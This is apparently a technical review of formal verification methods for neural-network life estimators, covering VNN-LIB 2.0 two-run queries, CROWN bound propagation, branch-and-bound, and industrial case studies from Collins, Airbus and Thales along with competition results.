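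A monotonicity query must state that the two inputs are equal in every entry except the one being tested. Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity requires entry i of the second input to be at least as large as entry i of the first, but it allows all the other entries to differ too. Read literally, this is much stronger than monotonicity, because any two inputs that agree in entry i must produce equal outputs, even if they differ everywhere else. A life estimator could then satisfy the formula only by ignoring vibration. With this mistake in the query, a tool would correctly report a counterexample for almost any useful estimator.

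### The query language

Proof tools usually read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and the property from one in VNN-LIB, the standard query language. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so a result of "unsatisfiable" means the tool has proved the property.

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query covered one network with one input and one output, so it could not refer to a second run. To compare two runs, users therefore merged two copies of the network into a single ONNX file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) describes two drawbacks of this workaround: the verifier cannot reuse results from one copy for the other, and the verified file is not the one deployed.

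Other properties required similar workarounds. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark that compares an aircraft controller's output with a linear function of its inputs. The specification language could not express this comparison directly, so the benchmark's designers had to add a connection that copies the network's inputs into its output.

VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, lets a query apply the same network several times. The query below checks the ordered form with m = 0 for the one-ReLU estimator from the section on missed failures, f(v, c) = 100 − 60v − 10c + 40 · max(0, c + v − 1.5), with vibration v between 0 and 0.5. It omits the opening line with the version number.

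```
(declare-network mild_run
  (declare-input x_mild real [2])
  (declare-output y_mild real [1]))
(declare-network severe_run
  (equal-to mild_run)
  (declare-input x_severe real [2])
  (declare-output y_severe real [1]))

(assert (>= x_mild[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= x_mild[0] 0.5))
(assert (== x_mild[0] x_severe[0]))
(assert (== x_mild[1] 0.0))
(assert (== x_severe[1] 1.0))
(assert (> y_severe[0] y_mild[0]))
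```

Entry 0 of each input is the vibration and entry 1 is the condition. The last line specifies a longer prediction under severe conditions. A window of 400 entries would need 380 equalities between the two inputs and 40 lines to fix the condition columns.

The `equal-to` line declares that both names refer to the same model file. According to Roy and colleagues, the tool can apply what it deduces about one copy to the other, which makes it much more efficient. The `real` keyword lets the tool calculate with exact real numbers, although the deployed program rounds. The `isomorphic-to` keyword is for networks with the same structure but different weights. An engineer could use it to check that a retrained estimator never predicts more than 10 hours above the old one.

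Tool developers and benchmark designers quickly adopted the new version, VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in this format. A set of 50 monotonicity problems on collision-avoidance networks exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

VNN-LIB 2.0 queries can also constrain values inside the network, but they must still describe the inputs in the form that the network reads. If the network reads standardised values, someone has to convert a requirement written in degrees or newtons, and a wrong conversion leads to a proof of the wrong property. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents an algorithm that automates this conversion. The engineer writes the requirement in ordinary units, and the algorithm solves the equations that connect these to the network's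 inputs.

The algorithm cannot handle requirements that mix "for every" with "there exists", because neither VNN-LIB nor the solvers support them. One such requirement is that every mild window has at least one physically possible severe counterpart with a shorter predicted life. This limitation rules out one natural way to handle sensor readings that change with the operating condition.

### Exact encoding of ReLU units

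Solvers easily handle the weighted sums in a network because these are linear equations. The ReLU units, y = max(0, z), are harder because each behaves differently for positive and negative z.

Suppose the tool knows that z lies between l and u over the whole domain. If l is zero or more, the unit is always on and y = z. If u is zero or less, it is always off and y = 0. Such units are called stable and need no special treatment. If l is negative and u positive, the unit is unstable, and the tool can describe it with an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

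- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

The conditions force y to equal z when a = 1, and force y to be 0 and z to be zero or less when a = 0, so the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly. This encoding, called big-M, turns the query into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026), which concerns models that several parties train together, uses this encoding for every unstable unit.

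Marabou, the solver that Athavale and colleagues extended, keeps each ReLU as a rule connecting the unit's input to its output, without using such a variable. It starts from values that may break some of these rules and corrects the violations one after another with a variant of the simplex algorithm for linear programs.

For f(v, c) with v from 0 to 1, the combined query contains two ReLU units, one from each copy. In the mild copy, z = v − 1.5 is always negative, so the unit is off. In the severe copy, z = v − 0.5 ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so the unit is unstable and there are two cases:

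- If it is off, v is at most 0.5 and the difference between the severe and mild predictions is −10 hours.
- If it is on, v is at least 0.5 and the difference is 40v − 30 hours, which is largest at v = 1, where it is +10.

The solver therefore returns v = 1 as a counterexample. If the domain stops at v = 0.5, only the first case remains, and the property holds with any margin up to 10 hours.

An exact encoding is both sound and complete because it neither adds nor removes any behavior of the network. However, the number of cases to check can double with every unstable unit.

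### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids checking each case separately, but the limits it computes may be too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe several versions, which differ in precision and in the computing resources they need.

The simplest verification method uses intervals. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, the tool takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. At a ReLU, it replaces negative limits with zero. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output.

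For f(v, c) with v between 0 and 0.5, both ReLU units are off. The mild prediction is 100 − 60v, which is between 70 and 100 hours, and the severe prediction is 90 − 60v, which is between 60 and 90 hours. If the tool bounds the two runs separately and then subtracts the mild prediction from the severe one, it can conclude only that the difference is between 60 − 100 = −40 and 90 − 70 = +20 hours. This range includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't settle whether the property holds. A difference of +20 would require v = 0 in the severe run and v = 0.5 in the mild run, but both runs share the same v.

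Bounding the difference directly gives

(90 − 60v) − (100 − 60v) = −10.

The vibration cancels, and the result proves the ordered form for every v from 0 to 0.5.

Intervals also lose such connections inside a single network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the results to get 2x₁. The true range is −2 to 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. The error can grow quickly with depth. When they replaced a more precise method with intervals in some inner layers, the limits became wider but were still sound. They moved by up to 5.6 on a network with four layers and by up to 792 on one with six.

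The more precise method is CROWN, which keeps limits that are linear functions of the network's inputs. Stable ReLU units are already linear. For an unstable unit, CROWN places the ReLU between two straight lines:

λz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where λ is between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. CROWN works backwards through the layers from the output, substituting these lines for the units. This produces two linear functions of the inputs, one that is never below the output and one that is never above it. A linear function is largest when each input is at one end of its range, so its maximum is easy to find. In the combined network, both copies' limits depend on the same v, so the −60v terms cancel without any special step.

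For v from 0 to 1, the unstable unit in the severe copy has l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5v. The difference is then at most −10 + 20v, which reaches +10 at v = 1. Because this bound is above zero, CROWN cannot prove the ordered form, and the property is in fact false on this range.

The lower limit on the difference is −10 + 40λ(v − 0.5), which depends on the choice of λ. Its lowest value is −10 hours with λ = 0 and −30 hours with λ = 1. The true range is −10 to +10, so the estimator satisfies the invariant form with ε = 10. CROWN proves this with λ = 0 but not with λ = 1. An extension, α-CROWN, adjusts λ separately for each unit to make the limits as tight as possible.

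Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound because their limits always enclose the true output, but they are incomplete because those limits may be too loose to prove a true property.

Two-run queries have an additional source of looseness. Suppose both copies of the network contain the term 40 · max(0, v − 0.5). This term does not depend on the condition, so it cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. But CROWN uses the upper line in the severe copy and the lower line in the mild one, which leaves a gap of 10 hours even with the best λ. A real network may have hundreds of such units.

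For this reason, some tools track the difference between each unit and its twin. This is harder when the two runs receive different inputs, as they do in a toggle test. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) states that reusing an earlier method's starting set unchanged in that situation gives unsound or imprecise results, and develops a new encoding to avoid this.

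### Branch-and-bound

If the limits are inconclusive, a tool can split the problem repeatedly, as in the toy example in the first section. Branch-and-bound does this in four steps:

1. Calculate an upper limit on g for the current piece of the domain.
2. If the limit is zero or less, the property holds on that piece.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the piece. If g is positive for any of them, report a counterexample and stop.
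4. If not, split the piece and return to step 1 for each part.

The tool can split the range of an input or split on a ReLU unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. For f(v, c) with v from 0 to 1, splitting on the unstable unit divides the range of v at 0.5. The tool proves the property for the lower part at once. On the upper part, the limit is still +10. If the tool has not yet tried v = 1, it may cut this part in half at 0.75.

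| Vibration v | ReLU in the severe copy | Difference (hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | off | −10 | proved |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | on | −10 to 0 | proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | on | 0 to +10 | counterexample at v = 1 |

The property is therefore false on the full range, but the two proofs remain valid for v up to 0.75.

Splitting can also rescue a true property that CROWN alone cannot prove. Suppose training adds a second unit that stops the unwanted rise early, so the estimator becomes

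f(v, c) = 100 − 60v − 10c + 40 · max(0, c + v − 1.5) − 40 · max(0, c + v − 1.6).

The prediction under severe conditions is now at least 6 hours shorter for every v from 0 to 1. But both units are unstable in the severe copy, and even with the best λ, CROWN's upper limit on the difference is +2 hours, which doesn't prove the property. If the tool splits on the first unit, the upper limit is −10 hours where that unit is off and −6 hours where it is on, which proves the property.

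Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks if the tool can keep splitting until every unit is either on or off. The network is then linear on each piece, so the limits are exact, and the number of pieces is finite. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines this search with the linear limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that its β part includes each split when it calculates the limits, which avoids solving a separate linear program for every piece. A graphics processor can then work on thousands of pieces in parallel.

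### Why the worst case is exponential

With k unstable units, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of "on" and "off". A toggle query contains two copies of the network, so it can have twice as many unstable units as a single network. If a network has 50 units and all of them are unstable in both copies, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The shared inputs rule out many of these, but identifying them may take a lot of computation.

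This growth is partly inherent in the problem. A ReLU network can represent 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built this way. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and one of the network's two outputs reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every clause. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses gives a network with 700 hidden units. A tool that could decide all such queries quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known method can do in every case.

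Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking monotonicity, which compares two runs of a ReLU network, is co-NP-complete, as is checking a range property on one run. In this theoretical sense, monotonicity is no harder to check, though its query is larger in practice.

The problem's complexity class also implies that a violation is easy to confirm once found. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a certificate for a closely related problem that lists which ReLU units are on and which are off. Fixing these states makes the network linear, so a linear program can find the violating input in reasonable time. In general, no comparably short certificate is known for the absence of violations.

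Having few inputs does not guarantee an easy proof either. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification remains NP-hard for a network with one input and one output. The proof encodes many true-or-false variables as the binary digits of one large number. A deep network's output can therefore vary in a very complicated way even along one axis, and a coarse grid of toggle tests would miss this.

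Running times vary widely in practice. Athavale and colleagues tested networks with up to 50 units on fairness properties, which require the decision to stay the same when two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute and the network is confident enough. For a network that rates credit risk, Marabou proved the property for gender in 10 seconds and for age in 11. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, Marabou found a counterexample for ethnicity in 26 seconds at a confidence threshold of 0.99. Proving the property at a threshold of 0.999 took 171 minutes. A proof can take longer than finding a counterexample because the verifier must cover every case instead of stopping at the first violation.

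### Covering condition changes inside the window

Even a proof of the ordered form does not cover conditions that change partway through a window, a gap described in the section on missed failures. To cover these, the engineer has to let the solver choose the condition at every step.

One way is to let each entry of the condition column range from 0 to 1 in both copies and require each entry in the second copy to be at least as large as the matching entry in the first. In VNN-LIB 2.0, this ordering takes one inequality per time step. The property then requires that the second prediction not exceed the first. Boetius and Leue enforce the same ordering inside the network. The solver picks any two numbers, and the front network sends the smaller one to the first copy and the larger one to the second.

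The ranges from 0 to 1 contain every pattern of mild and severe steps, so one proof covers all of them, for all sensor values in the domain. It also covers every pair of patterns in which the second is severe wherever the first is.

For example, in the four-step estimator from the section on missed failures, the condition column changes the prediction by −10 hours times the mean condition, plus 30 hours for each switch from mild to severe. For simplicity, suppose the first copy stays mild throughout. CROWN then calculates that the second prediction is at most 57.5 hours longer. The true maximum is 55 hours, for the pattern mild, severe, mild, severe. CROWN's limit is highest for three mild steps followed by a severe one. When the tool runs the network on that pattern, the prediction is 27.5 hours longer, so the tool finds a counterexample on its first attempt.

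The method is sound because a proof over a larger set covers every smaller set inside it. But if the condition is a flag that can only be 0 or 1, the ranges also contain values that never occur, such as 0.9, which may cause the tool to reject a correct estimator. For example, f(v, c) satisfies the ordered form at v = 0.6, but its prediction rises by 3 hours between c = 0.9 and c = 1. This counterexample is spurious if c is a two-valued flag, but it is a real failure if c is a continuous load.

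The engineer can exclude the in-between values by requiring each entry to be exactly 0 or 1. A mixed-integer solver accepts this restriction directly. For other tools, the engineer can use the encoding from the 3-SAT benchmark, in which part of the network computes a second output that is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the query requires that output to be zero or less. This encoding removes the spurious counterexamples, but it adds unstable units and may bring back up to 2³⁰ cases for a window of 30 steps. It therefore makes sense to try the plain ranges first and add the restriction only if the tool reports a counterexample with in-between values.

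Another approach, used in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, needs only one copy of the network. It bounds the slope of the output with respect to an input and proves monotonicity if the slope has the right sign everywhere. In f(v, c), the slope in c is −10 while c + v is below 1.5 and +30 above it. For v up to 0.5, the sum never exceeds 1.5, so the prediction falls steadily as c rises from 0 to 1. For larger v, the slope is positive at some values of c between 0 and 1, so this method also rejects the estimator.

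### Local and global proofs

The amount of computation a proof needs depends heavily on how much of the input space it covers. A local proof covers a small box around one recorded window. The condition still switches all the way from mild to severe, but each sensor reading can change only slightly. Most ReLU units are then likely to be stable, so the tool has few cases to check.

*veriFIRE* (2026) checks a wildfire detector using very narrow local queries. Each query fixes the background and target from one recorded sample and lets only the target's brightness vary. To do this, the researchers added a new first layer that takes the brightness as a single number and produces the corresponding image. Each proof has one free input, but it covers only that pair of background and target.

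An engineer could formally verify a life estimator the same way, by fixing the sensor readings of a recorded window and letting only the load vary. The proof would cover every load from lowest to highest, so it would rule out failures over narrow ranges of load, which a test at eleven loads could miss.

Local proofs leave most of the domain unchecked. With recorded windows at v = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, three proofs cover f(v, c) for v from 0 to 0.6. All three succeed, but the failure above v = 0.75 lies outside the boxes they cover. The unchecked share grows with the number of inputs. If each of 380 entries can move by 10% of its range in either direction, one box covers about 10⁻²⁶⁶ of the domain's volume, and 10,000 boxes cover at most 10⁻²⁶². Most of the uncovered windows could never occur, but those that could are also left unchecked.

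Boetius and Leue argue for global properties because a network in service will very probably meet inputs that are not close to any known one. Researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify with the tools of 2017. Boetius and Leue point to later successes in verifying global robustness and fairness, and suggest that trained networks may use far fewer on-off combinations than they could in theory. However, they did not test their own method.

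Global proofs often face nearly the worst case, at least for ordinary networks. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* reports that in unconstrained networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units, almost every unit was unstable over the whole domain. It suggests that longer running times, tighter limits or training aimed at easier proofs may well help, but does not pursue these options. Athavale and colleagues globally verified networks with at most 50 units. The bearing-life networks from Collins have at least 60,000 parameters, so the results from Athavale and colleagues do not show that a global proof is practical for networks of that size.

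Work on global two-run properties has mostly concerned classifiers. Every useful classifier has a boundary between classes, and two almost identical inputs on either side of it receive different answers, so it cannot always give similar inputs the same class. Athavale and colleagues therefore apply this requirement only where the network is confident, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* uses the same idea. Their credit-risk network had counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 but satisfied the property above 0.75. A life estimator returns a number, so the ordered form with m = 0 can hold everywhere without such a threshold.

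A global check can be useful even if it does not end in a proof. The branch-and-bound method in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* reports what share of the domain's volume it has proved safe and what share it has proved to violate the property. For the ordered form of f(v, c) with v from 0 to 1, the result would be 75% safe and 25% violating. These figures are not failure rates, because the windows in service are not spread evenly over the domain. But the engineer can see from the safe and violating regions where the estimator can be trusted, and the maintenance software could reject its prediction whenever the vibration exceeds 0.75.

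## Studies that applied proof and testing to real estimators

Engineers at Collins Aerospace, Airbus and Thales have run proof tools on networks meant for aircraft or satellite maintenance, and university researchers have done the same for battery and engine estimators. Nearly all of this work covers small changes to recorded inputs rather than a full switch of operating condition. It is still the best evidence of how long proofs take on estimators of realistic size and how many violations a simple search finds without proofs.

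### The Collins bearing-life study

In the 2023 Collins study, *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, researchers trained a network on degradation data from mechanical bearings, then checked its stability and monotonicity locally, around the windows in the test dataset.

Local properties are easier to state and to prove. Suppose the estimator predicts 100 hours for a recorded window x, and the engineer allows the prediction to change by up to 10 hours when the sensor readings change slightly. Since f(x) = 100 is known, the tool only has to show that f(x′) stays between 90 and 110 for every nearby window x′. This takes a single run of the network and a few linear constraints. In a toggle query over a box of windows, both predictions vary, so neither can be replaced by a known number.

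Kirov and colleagues combined abstract interpretation with simulation-based falsification to settle more cases. For example, if abstract interpretation limits the output to between 92 and 107 hours, the property holds. If the limits are 85 and 112, the result is inconclusive, but falsification can still refute the property by finding a nearby window with a prediction of, say, 111 hours. A case remains undecided only if the search also finds no violation. The researchers concluded from their numerical results that the approach was applicable.

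### The public benchmark

Along with the networks and example properties, Collins published its test data and the procedure for generating more properties. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, the three networks have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons. The benchmark has three types of property:

| Property | Inputs that may change | Requirement on the prediction |
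|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 entries of a recorded window, by 5% to 40% | Stays close to the original prediction |
| Monotonicity | Entries of a recorded window, shifted one way by 5% to 20% | Moves only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Entries within stated ranges | Lies within a stated range |

None of these is a toggle comparison. The monotonicity properties are the most similar, but they start from one recorded window with a known prediction. All the problems are available in VNN-LIB 1.0, a format that has no way to refer to a second run.

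The published networks may not have an operating-condition input to toggle. Ladner and colleagues mention flight phase, mission and environment only as inputs that a life estimator may have. To build a benchmark that toggles such an input, an engineer would first need to check what each of the networks' inputs means.

### Competition results from 2022 to 2026

The 2026 competition included 62 problems from this benchmark. The time limits added up to six hours, or just under six minutes per problem on average. Seven tools settled every problem, according to Ladner and colleagues:

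| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV, n2v, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA | 45 | 0 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 | 44 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 62 |

SobolBox is a testing tool that runs the network on points spread evenly through the allowed inputs, then searches around those with the highest and lowest outputs. It found all 17 violations in this benchmark without looking at the network's weights. Proof tools were still needed to be certain that the other 45 properties held, because no number of passed tests could have shown that. CORA proved all 45 but found no counterexamples, so CORA and SobolBox together would have settled every property.

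SobolBox also reports a property as true if the outputs it has computed stay within the limits, but its developer describes such answers as unsound. On a benchmark of image generators, two of its answers were wrong. The organisers rejected 17 answers that Agate, an early prototype, gave on the Collins problems. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

The benchmark's designers chose the sizes of the changes and ranges to produce problems of varying difficulty, so the 17 violations do not mean that the estimators fail 27% of the time. The published totals also do not separate the three property types.

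The benchmark no longer distinguishes between good tools. In 2022, 5 of the 11 teams listed it among the benchmarks they entered, compared with 11 of 13 in 2026. nnenum solved all 62 problems without a graphics processor, so specialised hardware is not essential. Vibecheck, which came second overall, is a new tool that its developers built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

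α,β-CROWN won overall in both years, solving 950 problems in 2022 and 3,164 of the 3,373 in the main track in 2026. The 2026 competition had different problems, so the increase does not measure how much faster the tools have become. A set of 186 problems on collision-avoidance networks is a better measure. When researchers first posed these problems, solving them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

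The 2026 results also suggest that the size of the declared domain can matter more than the size of the network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 local properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 500 times as many as the largest Collins network. The cersyve benchmark tests global properties, which must hold everywhere in the bounded state space of a control task. Three tools settled all 12 problems, but the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

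### Two-run properties in the competition

Other benchmarks in the 2026 competition had properties closer to the toggle comparison. One consists of 50 monotonicity problems on 31 collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Four tools found a counterexample for every problem, and CORA found one for 47, within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds. All 50 properties were false, so these results show that current tools can read and refute a two-run query, but not that they can prove one.

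A companion benchmark compares pairs of these networks that have the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and refuted the other four. PyRAT proved 40 and Vibecheck proved 34. Verifiers can therefore prove properties of two networks at once within a couple of minutes, at least when each network has five inputs.

The most relevant benchmark for life estimators is NN4Sys, whose networks return numbers that computer systems use. Some of these networks estimate how many database rows match a query. Some of the benchmark's properties require monotonicity, meaning that the larger of two inputs must give the larger output, and the rest limit the prediction error. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, while Vibecheck proved 184 and PyRAT proved 163. The networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters, and each property lets between one and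 308 inputs vary.

Tools have already proved monotonicity for estimators, some of them larger than the Collins networks. A toggle property has a similar mathematical form, but the tools may not be able to prove it for a life estimator. The difficulty of a proof depends on how the network combines the condition with the sensor readings, and a life estimator may do this in a more complicated way than a database estimator does.

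### Noise in a single column

In 2023, Pal and colleagues studied two convolutional networks that make estimates from time series. One estimates the charge of a lithium-ion battery from five features, and the other estimates the remaining life of a simulated aircraft engine from 17. They checked each network on 100 consecutive windows of 30 time steps, with noise that could affect one feature at one time step or at every step.

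They described the possible inputs as a star set, which contains all windows of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is the recorded window, the v's are fixed directions, and the α's are numbers that satisfy linear constraints. If one reading may vary by 2 units, the set needs only one direction, with a 1 in that reading's position and zeros elsewhere, and α₁ lies between −2 and 2. A layer of weighted sums turns one star set into another exactly, by transforming c and each v. The α's stay the same, so the method remembers which values vary together, unlike plain intervals. At a ReLU, the version that Pal and colleagues used may enlarge the set. Their results are therefore sound but incomplete.

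The time needed rose with the number of entries that could vary:

| Noise | Free entries, battery | Seconds per window, battery | Free entries, engine | Seconds per window, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, one step | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.1–1.3 |
| All features, one step | 5 | 0.8–0.9 | 17 | 9.7–11.2 |
| One feature, every step | 30 | 21 | 30 | 33–108 |
| All features, every step | 150 | 36–92 | 510 | Left out as too slow |

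The battery times are for noise between 1% and 5% of a feature's mean. Pal and colleagues ran the study on a laptop-class processor.

The researchers proved that the battery network's estimate stayed within 5% of the true charge for all 100 windows, even with 10% noise at every step in the single feature they tested. With noise in all five features, they proved this for every window at 1% noise but for none at 2.5%. At 2.5%, an average of about 74% of the calculated output range still lay within the permitted range. The calculated range can be wider than the true one, so some of those windows may have satisfied the property.

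For the battery, noise at the last time step alone gave the same results as noise at every step. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step may have the most influence on the estimate. If an operating-condition column behaves the same way, a change of conditions in the last step could affect the estimate almost as much as a change throughout the window.

The engine results were much worse, mostly because the network was inaccurate even without noise. The property required the estimate to stay within 10 cycles of the engine's true remaining life, so an estimate already 15 cycles off without noise would fail however stable the network was. With noise at one step, Pal and colleagues proved the property for 13% of windows at all three noise levels. With noise in one feature at every step, the share fell from 13% to 8% as the noise increased. Most of the failures therefore provide little evidence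 about stability. Requiring the estimate to stay close to the network's own noise-free prediction would have tested stability separately from accuracy. The noise levels are uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, while its results table gives 1%, 2.5% and 5%.

Pal and colleagues also checked whether the engine's predicted life falls over time, by fitting a straight line to successive limits on the prediction. They describe this as a guarantee that the prediction decreases, but a falling line shows only the overall trend. Individual predictions can still rise, as from 90 to 95 in the sequence 100, 90, 95, 80.

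Of these cases, noise in one feature at every step is closest to a toggle test because it changes a whole column, but it can change the 30 entries independently, while a toggle changes them together. A star set can represent the toggle with a single direction that has a 1 at every step of the condition column. One α between 0 and 1 covers every constant strength of the condition, which reduces the number of free variables from 30 to 1. To cover conditions that change within the window, the engineer would need all 30 again.

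Pal and colleagues used an extension of NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University that has improved since 2023. NNV now first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property. It then moves from coarse sets to more precise ones and, where possible, to exact analysis. This version settled all 62 Collins problems in 2026.

### Airbus's stress estimators

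In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) measured how much time a search for counterexamples saves. Airbus uses engineering simulations to calculate the stress on aircraft parts, but they are too slow for routine maintenance planning, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the results from 216 external loads. The networks were research prototypes with two hidden layers of 165 neurons each, 81 outputs and about 77,000 parameters per network.

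The networks do not read a time window, but the property is similar to the stability property in the Collins study. If every load changes by up to 5%, each of the 81 outputs must stay close to its original value:

- If the original value is between −10 and 10, the output may change by at most 1.
- Otherwise, it may change by at most 5% of the original value.

Airbus had previously checked whether outputs stayed within their limits by sampling random points around each input, which was slow and covered only part of the allowed changes. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced this with three methods, applied in sequence. A gradient-based search, or adversarial attack, first searched for changes that pushed an output past its limits. Where it found none, CROWN computed bounds on the outputs. An exact mixed-integer solver then checked the cases that those bounds left undecided.

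They applied this sequence to 1,000 test points. The table shows the results for two networks, one trained for two passes through the training data and the other for 500:

| Stage | Result, 2 passes | Time, 2 passes | Result, 500 passes | Time, 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 442 violated | 10.7 s | 448 violated | 11.5 s |
| CROWN | 554 proved | 2.0 s | 529 proved | 1.9 s |
| Exact solver | 4 proved | 3.9 s | 23 proved | 307 s |
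| All three stages | 1,000 settled | 16.6 s | 1,000 settled | 320 s |
| Exact solver alone | 1,000 settled | 267 s | 1,000 settled | 1,091 s |

The sequence was 16 times as fast as the exact solver for one network and 3.4 times as fast for the other. For the network with more training, the 23 points that reached the exact solver took about 13 seconds each, which made up 96% of the total time. The attack took about 0.01 seconds per point.

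The exact solver found no violation that the attack had missed. Search alone therefore found every false property, as it did on the Collins benchmark, although confirming this required the proofs. Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find once they train the networks to be more stable. Longer ordinary training did not reduce the share of violated points, which was 44.2% after two passes and 44.8% after 500.

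That share is high partly because a point counts as violated if any one of its 81 outputs changes by more than its limit, and some outputs were much more vulnerable than others. The limit also drops abruptly, from 1 at an output of 10 to about 0.5 just above it, and does not return to 1 until the output reaches 20. Most violations occurred above 10, which may partly reflect this stricter limit. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest examining whether looser limits are feasible.

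They also planned to speed up the exact solver by giving it CROWN's tighter limits. The competition tool α,β-CROWN already combined the two methods in this way in 2022, so a current tool would probably need less time than the Airbus study reported.

### Fault detection on satellites

Satellites turn by changing the speed of spinning discs called reaction wheels, and nobody can repair a failed wheel in orbit. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) examines a system from Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology that detects early signs of wheel failure. The system classifies a time series of wheel speed and friction as normal operation or as one of four types of anomaly, each with three levels of urgency.

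The software first fits a physical model that splits friction into dry friction, which does not depend on speed, and viscous friction, which is proportional to speed. It then finds sudden changes in dry friction and counts them by size in a histogram. Two small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, use histograms to identify two of the anomaly types, and simple thresholds identify the other two.

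Longuet and colleagues checked the networks with Marabou. For networks of this size, Marabou always finished with a proof or a counterexample, so they did not need a separate search to save time. Equipment experts helped them choose realistic disturbances of the original time series: random noise, a slowly growing sensor error, a change of scale, and missing data.

These disturbances affect the measurements, but the networks take histograms as input, so a complete proof would need the set of all histograms that a disturbed time series can produce. The developers had not designed the software with formal verification in mind, and an end-to-end proof could not be applied directly. One difficulty is that a tiny change in friction can make the software detect an extra jump or move a jump from one histogram bar to the next. Longuet and colleagues therefore proved properties of the two networks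 and used these to increase confidence in the whole system. To cover more than individual recordings, they also defined sets of inputs for which the classification is certain.

Many life estimators preprocess their inputs in a similar way. The bearing estimators at Paderborn, for example, take peak amplitudes from a vibration spectrum. If the engineer's property concerns the raw vibration signal, a proof about the network alone covers only the last part of the calculation. A designer who wants a proof that covers the whole calculation should keep the earlier steps simple, ideally using only weighted sums and other operations that proof tools support.

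### Searching first and proving the rest

Tool developers now commonly search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof. The search is quick, and each violation it finds eliminates a proof attempt that could not have succeeded. In the Airbus study, the exact solver spent about 1.2 seconds on each violated point that an attack had not already removed. Attacking all 1,000 points of the 500-pass network took 11.5 seconds, so finding about ten violated points would have saved as much time as the attack took.

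SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool in the 2026 competition, runs a gradient search, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and reports "unknown" if these don't settle the problem. In the main track, it found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. One large benchmark of text classifiers accounts for most of the violations. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple found 66% as many violations as α,β-CROWN and 24% as many proofs. Simple methods therefore find a large share of the violations, but most of the proofs need branch-and-bound or other heavier calculations.

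A search can also miss every counterexample. In the benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, SuperSimple found no violations among 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45. These networks are artificial, and the searches in the Collins and Airbus cases missed nothing. But if an estimator had such a hidden fault, more testing of the same kind would probably not reveal it. Treating a failed search as a proof can produce wrong answers. CGDTest, a gradient-based testing tool, gave 41 wrong answers in the 2022 competition, often by reporting that a property was true when other tools had found a counterexample.

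The same sequence could be used for an operating-condition property:

1. Run the toggle test on every recorded window and set aside those that fail.
2. For each remaining window, let the sensor readings vary within a small box and search for the largest difference between the severe and mild predictions.
3. Where the search finds no violation, use bound propagation on the combined two-copy network.
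4. Give the cases that are still undecided to a branch-and-bound or mixed-integer solver with a time limit.

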